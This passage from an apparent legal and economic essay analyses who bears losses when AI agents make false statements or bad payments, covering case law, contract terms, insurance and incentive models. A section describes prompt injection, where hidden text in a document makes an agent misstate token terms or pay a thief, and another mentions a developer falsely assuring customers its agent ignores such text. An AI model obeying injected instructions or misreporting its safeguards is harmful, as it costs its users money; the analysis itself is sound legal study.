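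According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue statement through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada was liable for its own failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, not under respondeat superior.

The decision helps the buyer in (e), but it has limited weight. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and the amount was so small that neither side had much reason to hire experts. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. A firm with detailed test results might have a better defence. However, its position would be worse in that its AI agent also made the sale, while Air Canada's chatbot only gave information.

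### The UK statement on AI harms

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published the final version of its legal statement on AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Courts do not have to follow it, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

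The taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI because AI is not a legal person and cannot be liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable if a human employee misuses AI. The final version adds a discussion of non-delegable duties. A hospital, for example, cannot escape its duty to treat patients safely by relying on someone else. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a public hospital trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool from an outside developer even if the trust had taken every reasonable precaution. The result for the patient is much the same as under respondeat superior, but these duties exist only in particular relationships, and an ordinary sale like the one in (e) is unlikely to create such a duty.

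In most other cases without a contract, the victim would have to prove negligence. A&O Shearman reports that a professional who fails to keep a human in the loop to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. Taken literally, this would make it risky for any professional to let an AI agent sign transactions without review. Courts may accept spending limits and automatic alerts as adequate oversight of small, routine payments. Letting an agent make unreviewed promises to buyers about what they are getting for $40,000 would be harder to defend.

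An operator also cannot easily avoid liability by arguing that the software acted independently. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous, the child's decision to use it does not usually relieve the adult of responsibility. Matthew Lavy, one of the statement's drafters, told the Law Gazette that in the real world "there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI".

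If a business presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority, the taskforce expects courts to treat the chatbot's false statements as the business's own. The business may be able to avoid this by clearly labelling the output as AI-generated and unreviewed. Such a disclaimer would be less convincing in (e), because the firm would be asking buyers to treat its AI agent's signature as binding while ignoring what the agent says about the tokens it is selling.

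In English law, the buyer could also claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 for a false statement that led to the contract. The seller has a defence if it proves that it reasonably believed the statement was true up to the time the contract was made. If nobody at the selling firm knew that the AI agent was making the statement, the firm will have trouble proving that anyone believed it.

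### Prompt injection and the scope of employment

Suppose an outsider hid a command in a document about the token, instructing any AI agent that read it to describe the token as redeemable at par, and the AI agent in (e) made its false statement because of that command. If courts treated the agent as an employee, they would have to decide whether it had departed from its job.

A human salesperson who believed a forged document and repeated it to a buyer would still be doing the job, but one who secretly sent the buyer's payment to an accomplice would not. An AI agent that obeys hidden text is more like the first salesperson, because it has no private purpose and has treated a stranger's words as an instruction. This is true even if the text makes it send the buyer's money to a thief. The transfer serves only the thief, but the agent has not chosen the thief over the firm the way a corrupt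 employee does.

The Restatement's test does not work well here because it depends on what the employee intended. The approach in *Bushey* is easier to apply. Prompt injection is a typical risk of letting an AI agent read strangers' documents, so a firm that saves money by letting an agent deal with buyers should bear that risk as part of its business.

Lior reaches a different result when a hacker takes control of an AI agent, treating the hacker as the agent's temporary principal. Because the hacker is usually hard to find and the operator can do little to prevent hacking, Lior would make the designer, programmer or manufacturer pay. This makes sense if the hacker breaks in through a flaw in the developer's software. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because the operator decides which documents the agent reads and what it can do afterwards.

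If the buyer sues for negligence, the firm could cite the taskforce's view on misuse by outsiders. As Whittaker summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, developers and deployers will not usually have to pay for such misuse if their AI posed no obvious danger. An AI agent that can sign contracts and will follow instructions in a stranger's document is arguably an obvious danger. But if the firm had taken sensible precautions and the outsider used a completely new technique, the firm was probably not negligent. The buyer would then recover from the firm under respondeat superior but not under negligence.

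### Failure (e)

Under current US law, the AI agent is probably a tool and has no employer, although the firm would be the natural candidate because it chose the agent, wrote its instructions and could switch it off. The agent's statement counts as the firm's own, and the buyer can claim $30,000 for negligent misrepresentation by showing that the firm was careless and that the buyer was justified in relying on the statement. Justified reliance may be hard to show if the buyer could have found the true terms on the issuer's website in a minute, particularly if the buyer trades tokens for a living.

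The members are not the AI agent's employer, since they did not choose it and had no say in how it worked. They are probably not the firm's employer either. They can tell the firm what kinds of investment they want, but the firm decides how to do the work, so it is an independent contractor. Lior's test also depends on control and leads to the same conclusion. If the members ran the AI agent themselves, without a firm, they would be its operators, and under Lior's approach each of them could owe the buyer the full $30,000 even if they were not partners.

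The members may be liable even though they are nobody's employer. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for a false statement that its legal agent wrongfully makes with apparent authority, even if the legal agent is a contractor. A buyer who knew the firm was selling for the members could reasonably assume it had authority to describe the tokens, but one who saw only a wallet address could not rely on apparent authority and would have to show that the members had actually authorised the firm to make such statements.

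The buyer may do better by cancelling the sale. US courts generally let a buyer cancel if a false statement about an important fact persuaded them to make the contract and they were justified in relying on it, even if the seller was not careless. The fund would return the $40,000 and take back tokens worth $10,000, so its members would lose only the $30,000 that the fund had gained from the false statement.

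If the buyer instead keeps the tokens and wins damages from the firm, the firm pays $30,000 out of its $100,000 and the fund keeps all $40,000. The firm would have trouble recovering the $30,000 from the members, because a principal does not normally have to reimburse a legal agent for losses caused by that agent's own carelessness.

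## Recovering from the developer, the wallet provider or an insurer

By this stage the firm or its members usually bear the loss, and they may try to recover it from the developer, the wallet provider or an insurer. They should read the contracts first, because the terms the firm accepted when it set up the AI agent are written to block most other claims against the developer and the wallet provider.

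### What the terms say

Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) make the user responsible for every transaction through its wallet for AI agents, whether or not the user authorised it. They expressly make the user responsible for protecting the agent against prompt injection. Circle does not promise that its spending limits will always work, and it accepts no duty to notice abnormal behaviour. It disclaims all responsibility for losses from hacking and caps its total liability at $250 (0.5% of the $50,000 stolen in (c)), even if someone had warned it that the loss was possible.

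The user must give Circle 60 days' notice before bringing any claim, and must bring it within a year. Disputes go to individual arbitration or a small claims court, unless the user opts out within 30 days of first receiving the terms.

The user also gives Circle an indemnity, promising to cover its losses and legal fees if somebody else brings a claim. The indemnity applies if another person uses the wallet with the user's private key, or if the user has broken the terms. Since the terms forbid connecting an AI agent without adequate controls against unintended transactions, Circle could cite the hijacking in (c) as evidence of a breach. If the members sued Circle, Circle could then recover its losses and legal fees from the firm, leaving less of the firm's $100,000 for the members.

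Developers usually cap their liability based on what the customer has paid. A business can recover at most its last 12 months of payments to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. A firm that spends $200 a month could therefore recover no more than $2,400. For consumers, the cap is 12 months of payments or $100, whichever is greater, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms accept no liability for beta services, so a firm should check whether the feature that makes its payments is still in beta.

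Anthropic's terms, in an extract from ConductAtlas, exclude indirect and consequential damages, including lost profits. The $50,000 might count as a direct loss, but the return the members would have earned on it probably would not.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) describe an indemnity that protects customers who build on its models against claims that the model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property. This does not help a firm whose AI agent has paid a thief.

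### What a court may refuse to enforce

A company can rely on its terms only if the customer agreed to them. A related item in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to send a dispute over xAI's Grok subscriptions to arbitration because the notice on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. Circle requires the human user to accept its terms before an AI agent uses the platform, but a clause in those terms also treats the agent's acceptance as the user's. If the user never saw the terms, Circle cannot use that clause to prove the user agreed to it. It would have to rely on UETA, under which the agent's click probably counts as the user's own.

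Courts are also reluctant to let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing. Delaware law governs Circle's terms, and in *Abry Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006) a Delaware court refused to apply a $20 million cap if the seller of a business had knowingly lied in the contract. The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Neither rule removes a cap just because the software was faulty.

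Consumers have more protection. A US court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, meaning one that is grossly one-sided and that the customer had no real chance to negotiate. In the UK, a business cannot exclude a consumer's right to paid digital content of satisfactory quality, and its other terms must be fair. EU law also lets courts disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts. The firm in the example runs a $2,000,000 fund, so it would probably not qualify as a consumer.

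### Product liability and lost money

The members may never have agreed to the developer's terms, so they could try a product liability claim. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The EU's revised directive explicitly treats software as a product (Council of the European Union, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). An older AI agent can also be covered if the developer substantially modifies it after that date.

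Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any of these. A customer may therefore have a claim if a defective AI agent deletes their family photographs, but probably not if it sends their savings to a thief, because nothing has been damaged and the payment records are accurate.

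US law reaches a similar result through the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines, which had broken down and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that the companies had to rely on contract law, because a customer can bargain for a warranty or pay less and accept the risk. That was a maritime case, but most states have a similar rule.

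The rule can also block people who had no contract with the defendant. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers stole card details from a grocery chain, and banks had to replace cards and refund customers. A federal appeals court barred the banks from recovering from the grocer in tort, partly because the card networks' contracts already dealt with such losses. The members in (c) would face the same argument. They could reply that the thief took their property, but that argument is stronger against the thief than against a developer whose product damaged nothing.

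Fraud is the most useful exception here. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier changed how it made helicopter clutches and falsely certified that it had not. The California Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim although nobody had been hurt. But the false certificates had exposed Robinson to claims from anyone injured in a crash, so a court could decline to extend the ruling to a lie about payment software. Many states also allow a claim if a lie persuaded the customer to sign the contract.

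### What California's AB 316 changes

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from raising the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it narrow but targeted.

It leaves every other defence in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In (c), the developer could not argue that the model chose to pay the thief, but could still argue that the thief wrote the hidden text and that the firm should have used a list of approved payees.

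AB 316 also does not create a new right to compensation. Claimants must still overcome the economic loss rule before the division of fault matters. If the firm sued and a jury found it 40% at fault, it could recover $30,000 of the $50,000 loss. If the members sued, they might recover all $50,000 from the developer, because they did nothing wrong and California normally makes each careless defendant liable for a victim's entire financial loss. The developer would then have to pursue the firm for its 40% share.

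The law applies to operators too. If the buyer in (e) sues in California, the firm cannot argue in its defense that its AI agent made up the promise on its own.

### When the vendor is a legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a hiring case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is the leading ruling on whether a company that supplies AI can be its customer's legal agent.

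Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent, even though software did the rejecting, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates.

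Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company has not taken part in the decision. She also worried about a gap in the law. If a vendor designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without telling employers, and the vendor could not be liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

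The ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved them. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reported that Workday also had to face claims over its screening of applicants in California. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse wider class actions. It argues that employers made the decisions and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny.

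Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that whether a software company is its customer's agent depends on who has the power to decide. Under this test, a company is an agent if recruiters almost always follow its software's recommendations, even if they are free to ignore them. A developer that publishes a model for others to run is not an agent, because nobody has delegated anything to it. Agency law also requires the customer to have control. Chang argues that customers keep enough control if they can reconfigure the software, override it or end the contract, even though they often cannot inspect how it decides.

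The same test would produce different results for the companies behind a payment. A company that runs an AI bookkeeper for its customers and lets it decide which invoices to pay resembles Workday. A wallet provider that signs whatever valid request it receives is more like the spreadsheet maker. Circle's terms also deny that it is anyone's agent, but Chang notes that such labels do not determine whether a company is one. A developer that only sells access to a model is probably a toolmaker too.

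*Mobley* would be an imperfect precedent here, because it depends on statutes that make an employer's agents directly liable, and no general statute makes agents directly liable to people who lose money. But a legal agent already owes its principal duties of care and loyalty, so a firm that could show the bookkeeping company was its agent would not need such a statute. Many courts also let claims for breach of fiduciary duty proceed despite the economic loss rule.

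The firm would still face the liability cap it had accepted. The members might do better if the firm had authority to appoint the company as a subagent, because a subagent also owes duties to the original principal. They could argue that they had never agreed to the cap. Chang expects vendors and customers to use indemnities to redistribute the cost of agency liability. Under terms like Circle's, that would put the cost back on the customer.

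### What insurance may cover

An insurer can owe money without having done anything wrong, so insurance avoids most of these problems. The main obstacle is the wording of the policy. Three kinds of policy are relevant:

- **Crime insurance** covers stolen money, usually including money that the firm holds for others. Many policies exclude cryptocurrency unless the firm buys an extension.
- **Cyber insurance** mainly covers the cost of investigating a break-in, restoring data and dealing with claims over leaked information. Cover for stolen funds is often an extra with a lower limit.
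- **Professional liability insurance** covers clients' claims that the firm did its work carelessly. If the members in (d) won $300,000 for poor diversification, a suitable policy could pay the $200,000 that the firm could not. It would pay them nothing if the trades were prudent and the market simply fell.

Two cases under New York law show how a crime insurer might dispute (c). In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), Universal American, a health insurer, lost more than $18 million when health care providers used its computer system to submit claims for services they had never provided. New York's highest court held that Universal American's policy covered hacking, not false information from authorised users. In *Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance* (2018), thieves altered e-mails so that Medidata's system displayed them as coming from its president, and an employee sent the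 thieves nearly $4.8 million. A federal appeals court held that the policy covered this loss because the thieves had manipulated the e-mail system.

An ordinary fake invoice resembles the false claims in *Universal American*. Hidden text that takes over an AI agent is closer to the attack in *Medidata*, since it changes how the firm's software behaves. The insurer could still point out that the invoice arrived through the normal channel and that the firm had told the agent to read it. Many policies also have a separate, lower limit for payments that a thief tricks the firm into making.

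Insurers have begun to exclude AI as well. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions matter little in (c), because general liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage and would rarely pay for stolen money. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies, which removes cover for any claim connected with the use of AI. A firm whose professional liability policy contains that exclusion could have no cover under it for anything its AI agent does.

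Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. If an AI agent misread 1% of invoices in testing and later misreads 5%, the firm using it may have a claim. One bad payment by an agent that still performs as expected might not qualify, so a firm should ask whether a policy covers individual mistakes or only a decline in performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. Insurers generally price this kind of cover by assessing the particular system, so there is no standard rate.

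Insurers also find the risk hard to price. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li attributes this to thin records of what agents did and behaviour that varies from one run to the next. Detailed logs could therefore help a firm get cover as well as prove a claim.

### Failure (c) with a known flaw and with an exposed key

In one version of (c), the developer has known for two months that text hidden in invoices can make its AI agent pay strangers, but still tells customers that the agent ignores such text. In a second version, the firm accidentally posts its wallet credentials in a public code repository, and the thief uses them to send himself $50,000 without involving the AI agent. The table shows the likely results under US law.

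| | Flaw the developer knew about | Key the firm left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Up to 12 months' fees, or possibly the full $50,000 if the developer lied | Probably nothing |
| Product liability | Probably nothing, unless a fraud claim succeeds | Nothing |
| Vendor as legal agent | Possible if the vendor ran the AI agent, but not if it only sold access to a model | Nothing |
| Insurance | Possible, but the insurer may dispute how the theft happened or rely on an AI exclusion | Probably covered by a crime policy that includes cryptocurrency and hacking |

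The developer's false assurance helps the firm more than the known flaw does, because it could support a fraud claim, which may defeat both the cap and the economic loss rule. The firm would have to show that the developer knew the statement was false and that the firm relied on it, so it should keep a copy of the assurance and a record of why it chose the product. If the developer had kept quiet, the firm would also have to prove that the developer had a duty to disclose the flaw. The EU directive would not help in either case.

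In the case of the exposed key, the firm can blame only itself and the thief. The developer's software did not contribute to the theft, and Coinbase's *Terms of Service* for its Base network, like Circle's terms, make users responsible for anything signed with their private key.

Yet the firm may have an easier insurance claim if its key was exposed. Crime policies have covered hacking by strangers with stolen credentials for years, and the firm's carelessness does not normally defeat the claim. On a $50,000 loss with a $10,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $40,000.

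The firm could lose that cover if it had described its security inaccurately when it applied. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation. If a firm told its insurer that it kept its keys in secure storage and then published one, the insurer would probably check whether that statement had ever been true.

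An insurer that pays for the loss caused by the known flaw can usually take over the firm's claim against the developer. Its claim is no better than the firm's, so it would also need to prove fraud to recover more than a year's fees.

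## Choosing an allocation that makes someone supervise

The rule for who pays after a bad transaction also affects whether anyone checks the AI agent beforehand. Economists have studied this problem for decades with a simple model of accidents, which fits the $500,000 trading loss in (d) well.

### What supervision costs and saves

In the model, someone spends an amount x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that costs L. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar usually helps less than the one before. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x)L, and the best level of care minimizes this total.

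Suppose the firm can leave the AI agent alone, check a sample of its trades each week, or approve every trade in advance. The figures below, including L = $500,000, are invented.

| | Yearly cost of review | Yearly risk of the loss | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Spot review | $10,000 | 3% | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Approval of everything | $40,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $45,000 |

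Spot review is best, because it costs $10,000 and prevents $35,000 of expected losses. Approving every transaction would cost another $30,000 and prevent only another $10,000. It would become the cheapest option only if a failure could cost more than $1.5 million, which is most of the fund.

American courts sometimes define carelessness in a similar way. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this test to AI and counts human oversight as part of the burden. On the figures above, a firm would be careless if it did no review, but not if it did spot reviews.

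Given Kolt's doubts about monitoring AI agents, a 3% risk may be optimistic. But spot review would be worth its cost even if it reduced the risk only to 7%, since the total would then be $45,000.

### An operator who cannot pay

The cheapest option overall may not be the cheapest for the operator. An operator that bears none of the loss gains nothing by spending $10,000 on spot review, so it will not review. Making the operator bear the whole loss solves this problem only if the operator can pay.

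The economist Steven Shavell analysed operators who cannot pay their full liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He explained that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either one takes everything. The firm in (d) has $100,000, so it will act as if the loss were $100,000.

| What the operator stands to lose | Its yearly cost with no review | Its yearly cost with spot review | What it will do |
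|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10,000 | No review |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 | No review |
| About $143,000 | $14,300 | $14,300 | Either |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | Spot review |

Skipping the review saves the firm $3,000 a year but raises its members' expected loss by $28,000. The firm would switch to spot review only if it stood to lose about $143,000, or 29% of the total loss.

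A firm can have more at stake than its current assets. If the members would dismiss it after a loss like (d), it would also lose its future profits from managing the fund, and $43,000 of those profits would be enough to make review worthwhile. An established manager with loyal clients therefore has a better reason to supervise than a new company that its owners could close and replace.

Insurance could make up for the missing assets, but the firm has little reason to buy it. If the firm did spot reviews, full cover at a fair price would cost $15,000 a year. Four-fifths of that premium would pay for losses the firm could never have paid itself. The premium and the reviews together would cost $25,000 a year, while the firm's expected cost would be $10,000 if it neither insured nor reviewed.

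The members or a legislature could therefore require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that either requirement may keep out small operators whose services are worth having. Compulsory insurance improves supervision only if the insurer can observe it. An insurer that sees the review records can charge $15,000 to a firm that reviews and $50,000 to one that does not, which gives the firm a strong reason to review. If the insurer cannot tell the two apart, it must charge both the same, and an insured firm gains nothing by reviewing.

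### Strict liability compared with negligence

The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which the operator pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, an operator that does spot reviews pays nothing if the AI agent still loses the money. This gives the operator a stronger incentive to review, because doing so removes its liability instead of only making it less likely.

This is why Shavell found that operators with few assets are less of a problem under negligence. A firm with $120,000 in assets would not review under strict liability, because reviewing would cost it $13,600 a year and not reviewing would cost $12,000. Under negligence, it would review, because reviewing would cost $10,000. Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) showed that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it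 than negligence. That makes little difference here, since paying for the review out of the firm's assets only lowers the asset level above which it would review under strict liability from about $143,000 to $139,000.

The advantage of negligence also depends on how likely the members are to prove carelessness. If an operator that can pay the full $500,000 does no review, its expected liability is $50,000 multiplied by the chance that the members can prove it was careless. It will spend $10,000 on review only if that chance is more than 20%. For the firm with $120,000, the chance would have to be more than 83%. For the firm with $100,000, reviewing and not reviewing would cost the same even if proof were certain.

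An operator may therefore neglect supervision because it cannot pay or because courts rarely hold it liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for keeping these two problems apart, and they need different remedies. If the members could prove carelessness only 10% of the time, a solvent operator would face an expected cost of $5,000 and would not review. Tripling the damages would raise that cost to $15,000, which would be enough to make the operator review. It would have no effect on a firm with only $100,000, which could not pay even the original damages in full.

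Records matter because the operator usually controls the evidence. Suppose the members would win half the time with the AI agent's logs and a tenth of the time without them. An operator that did no review could cut its expected liability from $25,000 to $5,000 by not keeping logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favours judging fault by how the person and the software planned the task together, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of their interaction is genuinely unavailable. For transactions, it would make sense to go further and hold an operator strictly liable whenever it failed to keep adequate logs, so that it has an incentive to keep them.

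Negligence can also encourage people to use an AI agent too much. Suppose the agent saves the firm $20,000 a year in wages but, even with spot review, costs everyone together $25,000, made up of $10,000 for review and $15,000 in expected losses. The firm should not use it. Under strict liability, a solvent firm would bear the whole $25,000 and give up the agent. Under negligence, it would pay for the review, leave the expected losses to the members, and keep the agent.

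### When the developer can also reduce the risk

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, though more than one party can fill the role.

Suppose the developer can halve the risk by spending $1,000 per operator to improve its software. The table gives the total yearly cost for each combination.

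| | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $50,000 | $26,000 |
| Spot review | $25,000 | $18,500 |
| Approval of everything | $45,000 | $43,500 |

The developer should make the fix and the operator should do spot reviews. If the developer bears the whole loss, it will make the fix, but the operator will stop reviewing, for a total of $26,000. If a solvent operator bears the whole loss, it will review, but the developer will have no direct reason to make the fix, for a total of $25,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that a party able to reduce the harm but not exposed to it will invest too little.

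The developer might still sell the fix. With spot review in place, the fix would save a fully liable operator $7,500 a year, so the operator should be willing to pay $1,000 for it. This works only if the operator can tell a safer AI agent from a riskier one, which is difficult without independent tests.

Sharing the loss can give both parties a reason to act, but an equal split would fail here. Once the developer has made the fix, spot review prevents only $17,500 of expected losses. An operator that bears half the loss would have to spend $10,000 on review to save $8,750, so it would skip the review. For both parties to act, the operator has to bear at least 57% of the loss and the developer at least 13%. If the operator bore 70% and the developer 30%, both would have enough reason to act, provided the operator could pay its $350,000 share.

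Courts are unlikely to produce such an exact split. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 AI law as dividing liability for certain discriminatory decisions between developers and the businesses using their systems, according to relative fault. A jury would decide the percentages after the loss, and the legal consequences may influence its decision. The paper cites Best and Donohue's finding that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in states where this would leave the victim with nothing.

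### Comparing the possible payers

Ideally, whoever pays for a bad transaction can see what the AI agent is doing and can afford the loss, but no candidate fully meets both criteria.

| Who bears the loss | What they can see | Whether they can pay | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Little, unless the owner is also the operator | They have already lost the money | The operator does not supervise |
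| Operator, strictly | The instructions, logs and trades | Often not | Small firms gamble with other people's money |
| Operator, if negligent | The same | Often not | The operator keeps poor records or uses the AI agent too much |
| Developer | How its software behaves for many customers, but often not their full instructions or finances | Usually | Operators write vague instructions and stop checking |
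| Bank or card issuer | The payments, but not the instructions | Usually | Owners grow careless, and banks block AI agents |
| Shared | Each party sees its own part | At least one usually can | Each relies on the others, and they argue about percentages |

**The owner.** Leaving the loss with the owner works reasonably well if the owner also runs the AI agent. A Robinhood customer who could lose their own $500,000 has a strong reason to review the agent's trades. This allocation works badly for a fund. Spot review would save the average member $87.50 a year in expected losses, so no member would pay $10,000 for it alone, although all 400 could split the cost at $25 each.

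The operator is in the best position to supervise the AI agent because it writes the instructions, sees the results and can stop the agent. In the 1980s, the economist and lawyer Alan Sykes used similar reasoning to explain why employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The threat of damages does little to make an employee careful if the employee could never pay them, so it helps to make an employer who can supervise the employee liable. An AI agent is an extreme example, since it has no money at all. But if the employer can't pay either, the threat does little to make it supervise, as with the firm with $100,000.

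The developer can usually pay more and can fix a fault for all its customers at once, but it may not know how much money each customer has put under the agent's control. Suppose it charged the firm $2,400 a year and had to cover every loss. If the firm did no review, the developer's expected cost would be $25,000 a year, even with the fix. It would have to raise the price sharply, limit transaction size, or require customers to supervise. Requiring supervision would be the most useful response, but the developer would need a way to check that customers complied.

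**The bank or card issuer.** A bank can notice a payment to a new or suspicious account, which would help in (c). But it would have no reason to stop the trades in (d), because it can't tell a bad investment from a good one. Banks gain little from customers' use of outside AI agents, so the simplest response is to block the agents or make customers pay for their mistakes, as several US banks have already done. Making banks pay for every mistake would give them an even stronger reason to block AI agents, including well-supervised ones. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the growing use of these tools to lead to litigation.

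On these criteria, the operator should normally bear most of the loss and have insurance or assets to cover it, and the developer should bear a smaller share. No country has tested that arrangement for AI agents, but two changes in payment rules provide evidence of how businesses respond when liability shifts.

### The US chip-card shift

American banks and shops were slow to adopt chip cards, which are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe. When someone used a counterfeit card in person, the card issuer generally paid for the fraud. In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that from 1 October 2015 the shop would pay instead if the issuer had provided a chip card but the shop had no terminal that could read it. The issuer would generally still pay if both or neither had adopted chips. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

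The rule moved the losses quickly. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compared data from shops' payment processors for the years to September 2014 and September 2016. Shops' fraud losses on in-person payments without a PIN rose sixfold as a share of sales. After the change, shops lost more than $9 per $10,000 of sales when the terminal read the magnetic stripe and about 2 cents when it read the chip. Issuers paid for most fraud on chip transactions, so the gap shows how much a shop could save by upgrading rather than how much fraud the chips prevented.

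Shops responded by accepting chip cards. The number of US locations that took Visa's chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3.7 million in June 2019, according to Visa (2019). Chips' share of in-person credit card spending rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to Fumiko Hayashi's 2025 briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

It is less clear how much fraud the change prevented. Visa reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at shops that had upgraded and by 62% at all US shops. In Hayashi's figures for debit cards, counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but was back up to $9.10 in 2021. On networks that traditionally require a PIN, it rose from $3.20 to $4.40 and then fell to $1.70. Visa's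 figures also cover credit cards and stop two years earlier, which may explain part of the difference.

Hayashi suspects that criminals found a way around the chips. They can copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal may then read the stripe instead. In many other countries fraud had suddenly moved online, but this did not happen in the United States. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that the online fraud rate was already rising before the change and continued to rise gradually.

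The chip-card evidence applies best to controls that are either present or absent. A court can easily check whether an operator's wallet had a list of approved payees or a limit on total trading, much as a card network can check whether a shop had a chip terminal. Spot review is harder to verify because a firm can glance at a few trades and call it a review. The chip-card rule also gave shops a reason to install terminals but no reason to reduce fraud in other ways. Operators of AI agents could likewise adopt the required control and do nothing more.

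Some small shops had bought terminals by the deadline but were still liable while they waited for the certification needed to use them. A small operator could face a similar problem if it needed the developer or wallet provider to switch on a control.

### The UK reimbursement rule

The UK rule that makes banks reimburse scam victims splits the cost equally between the bank that sent the money and the bank that received it. Before the rule took effect in October 2024, many sending banks reimbursed customers under a voluntary code, but receiving banks generally paid nothing, even though only they could see signs that a thief was using a newly opened account.

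The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to study the results. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) used figures from 23 banks and other payment firms that handle 95% of these transfers. It compared scams that took place between April and December 2023 with those in the first year of the rule, and counted only scams that victims reported within six months.

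The value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%, and some did not reduce them at all. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code said its chief executive ordered a review because of the new liability. The firm then introduced better detection software and began holding suspicious payments.

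This is good evidence that liability made banks work harder, but weaker evidence of how much fraud the rule prevented. The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Also, firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to improve in the next, whatever the rules are.

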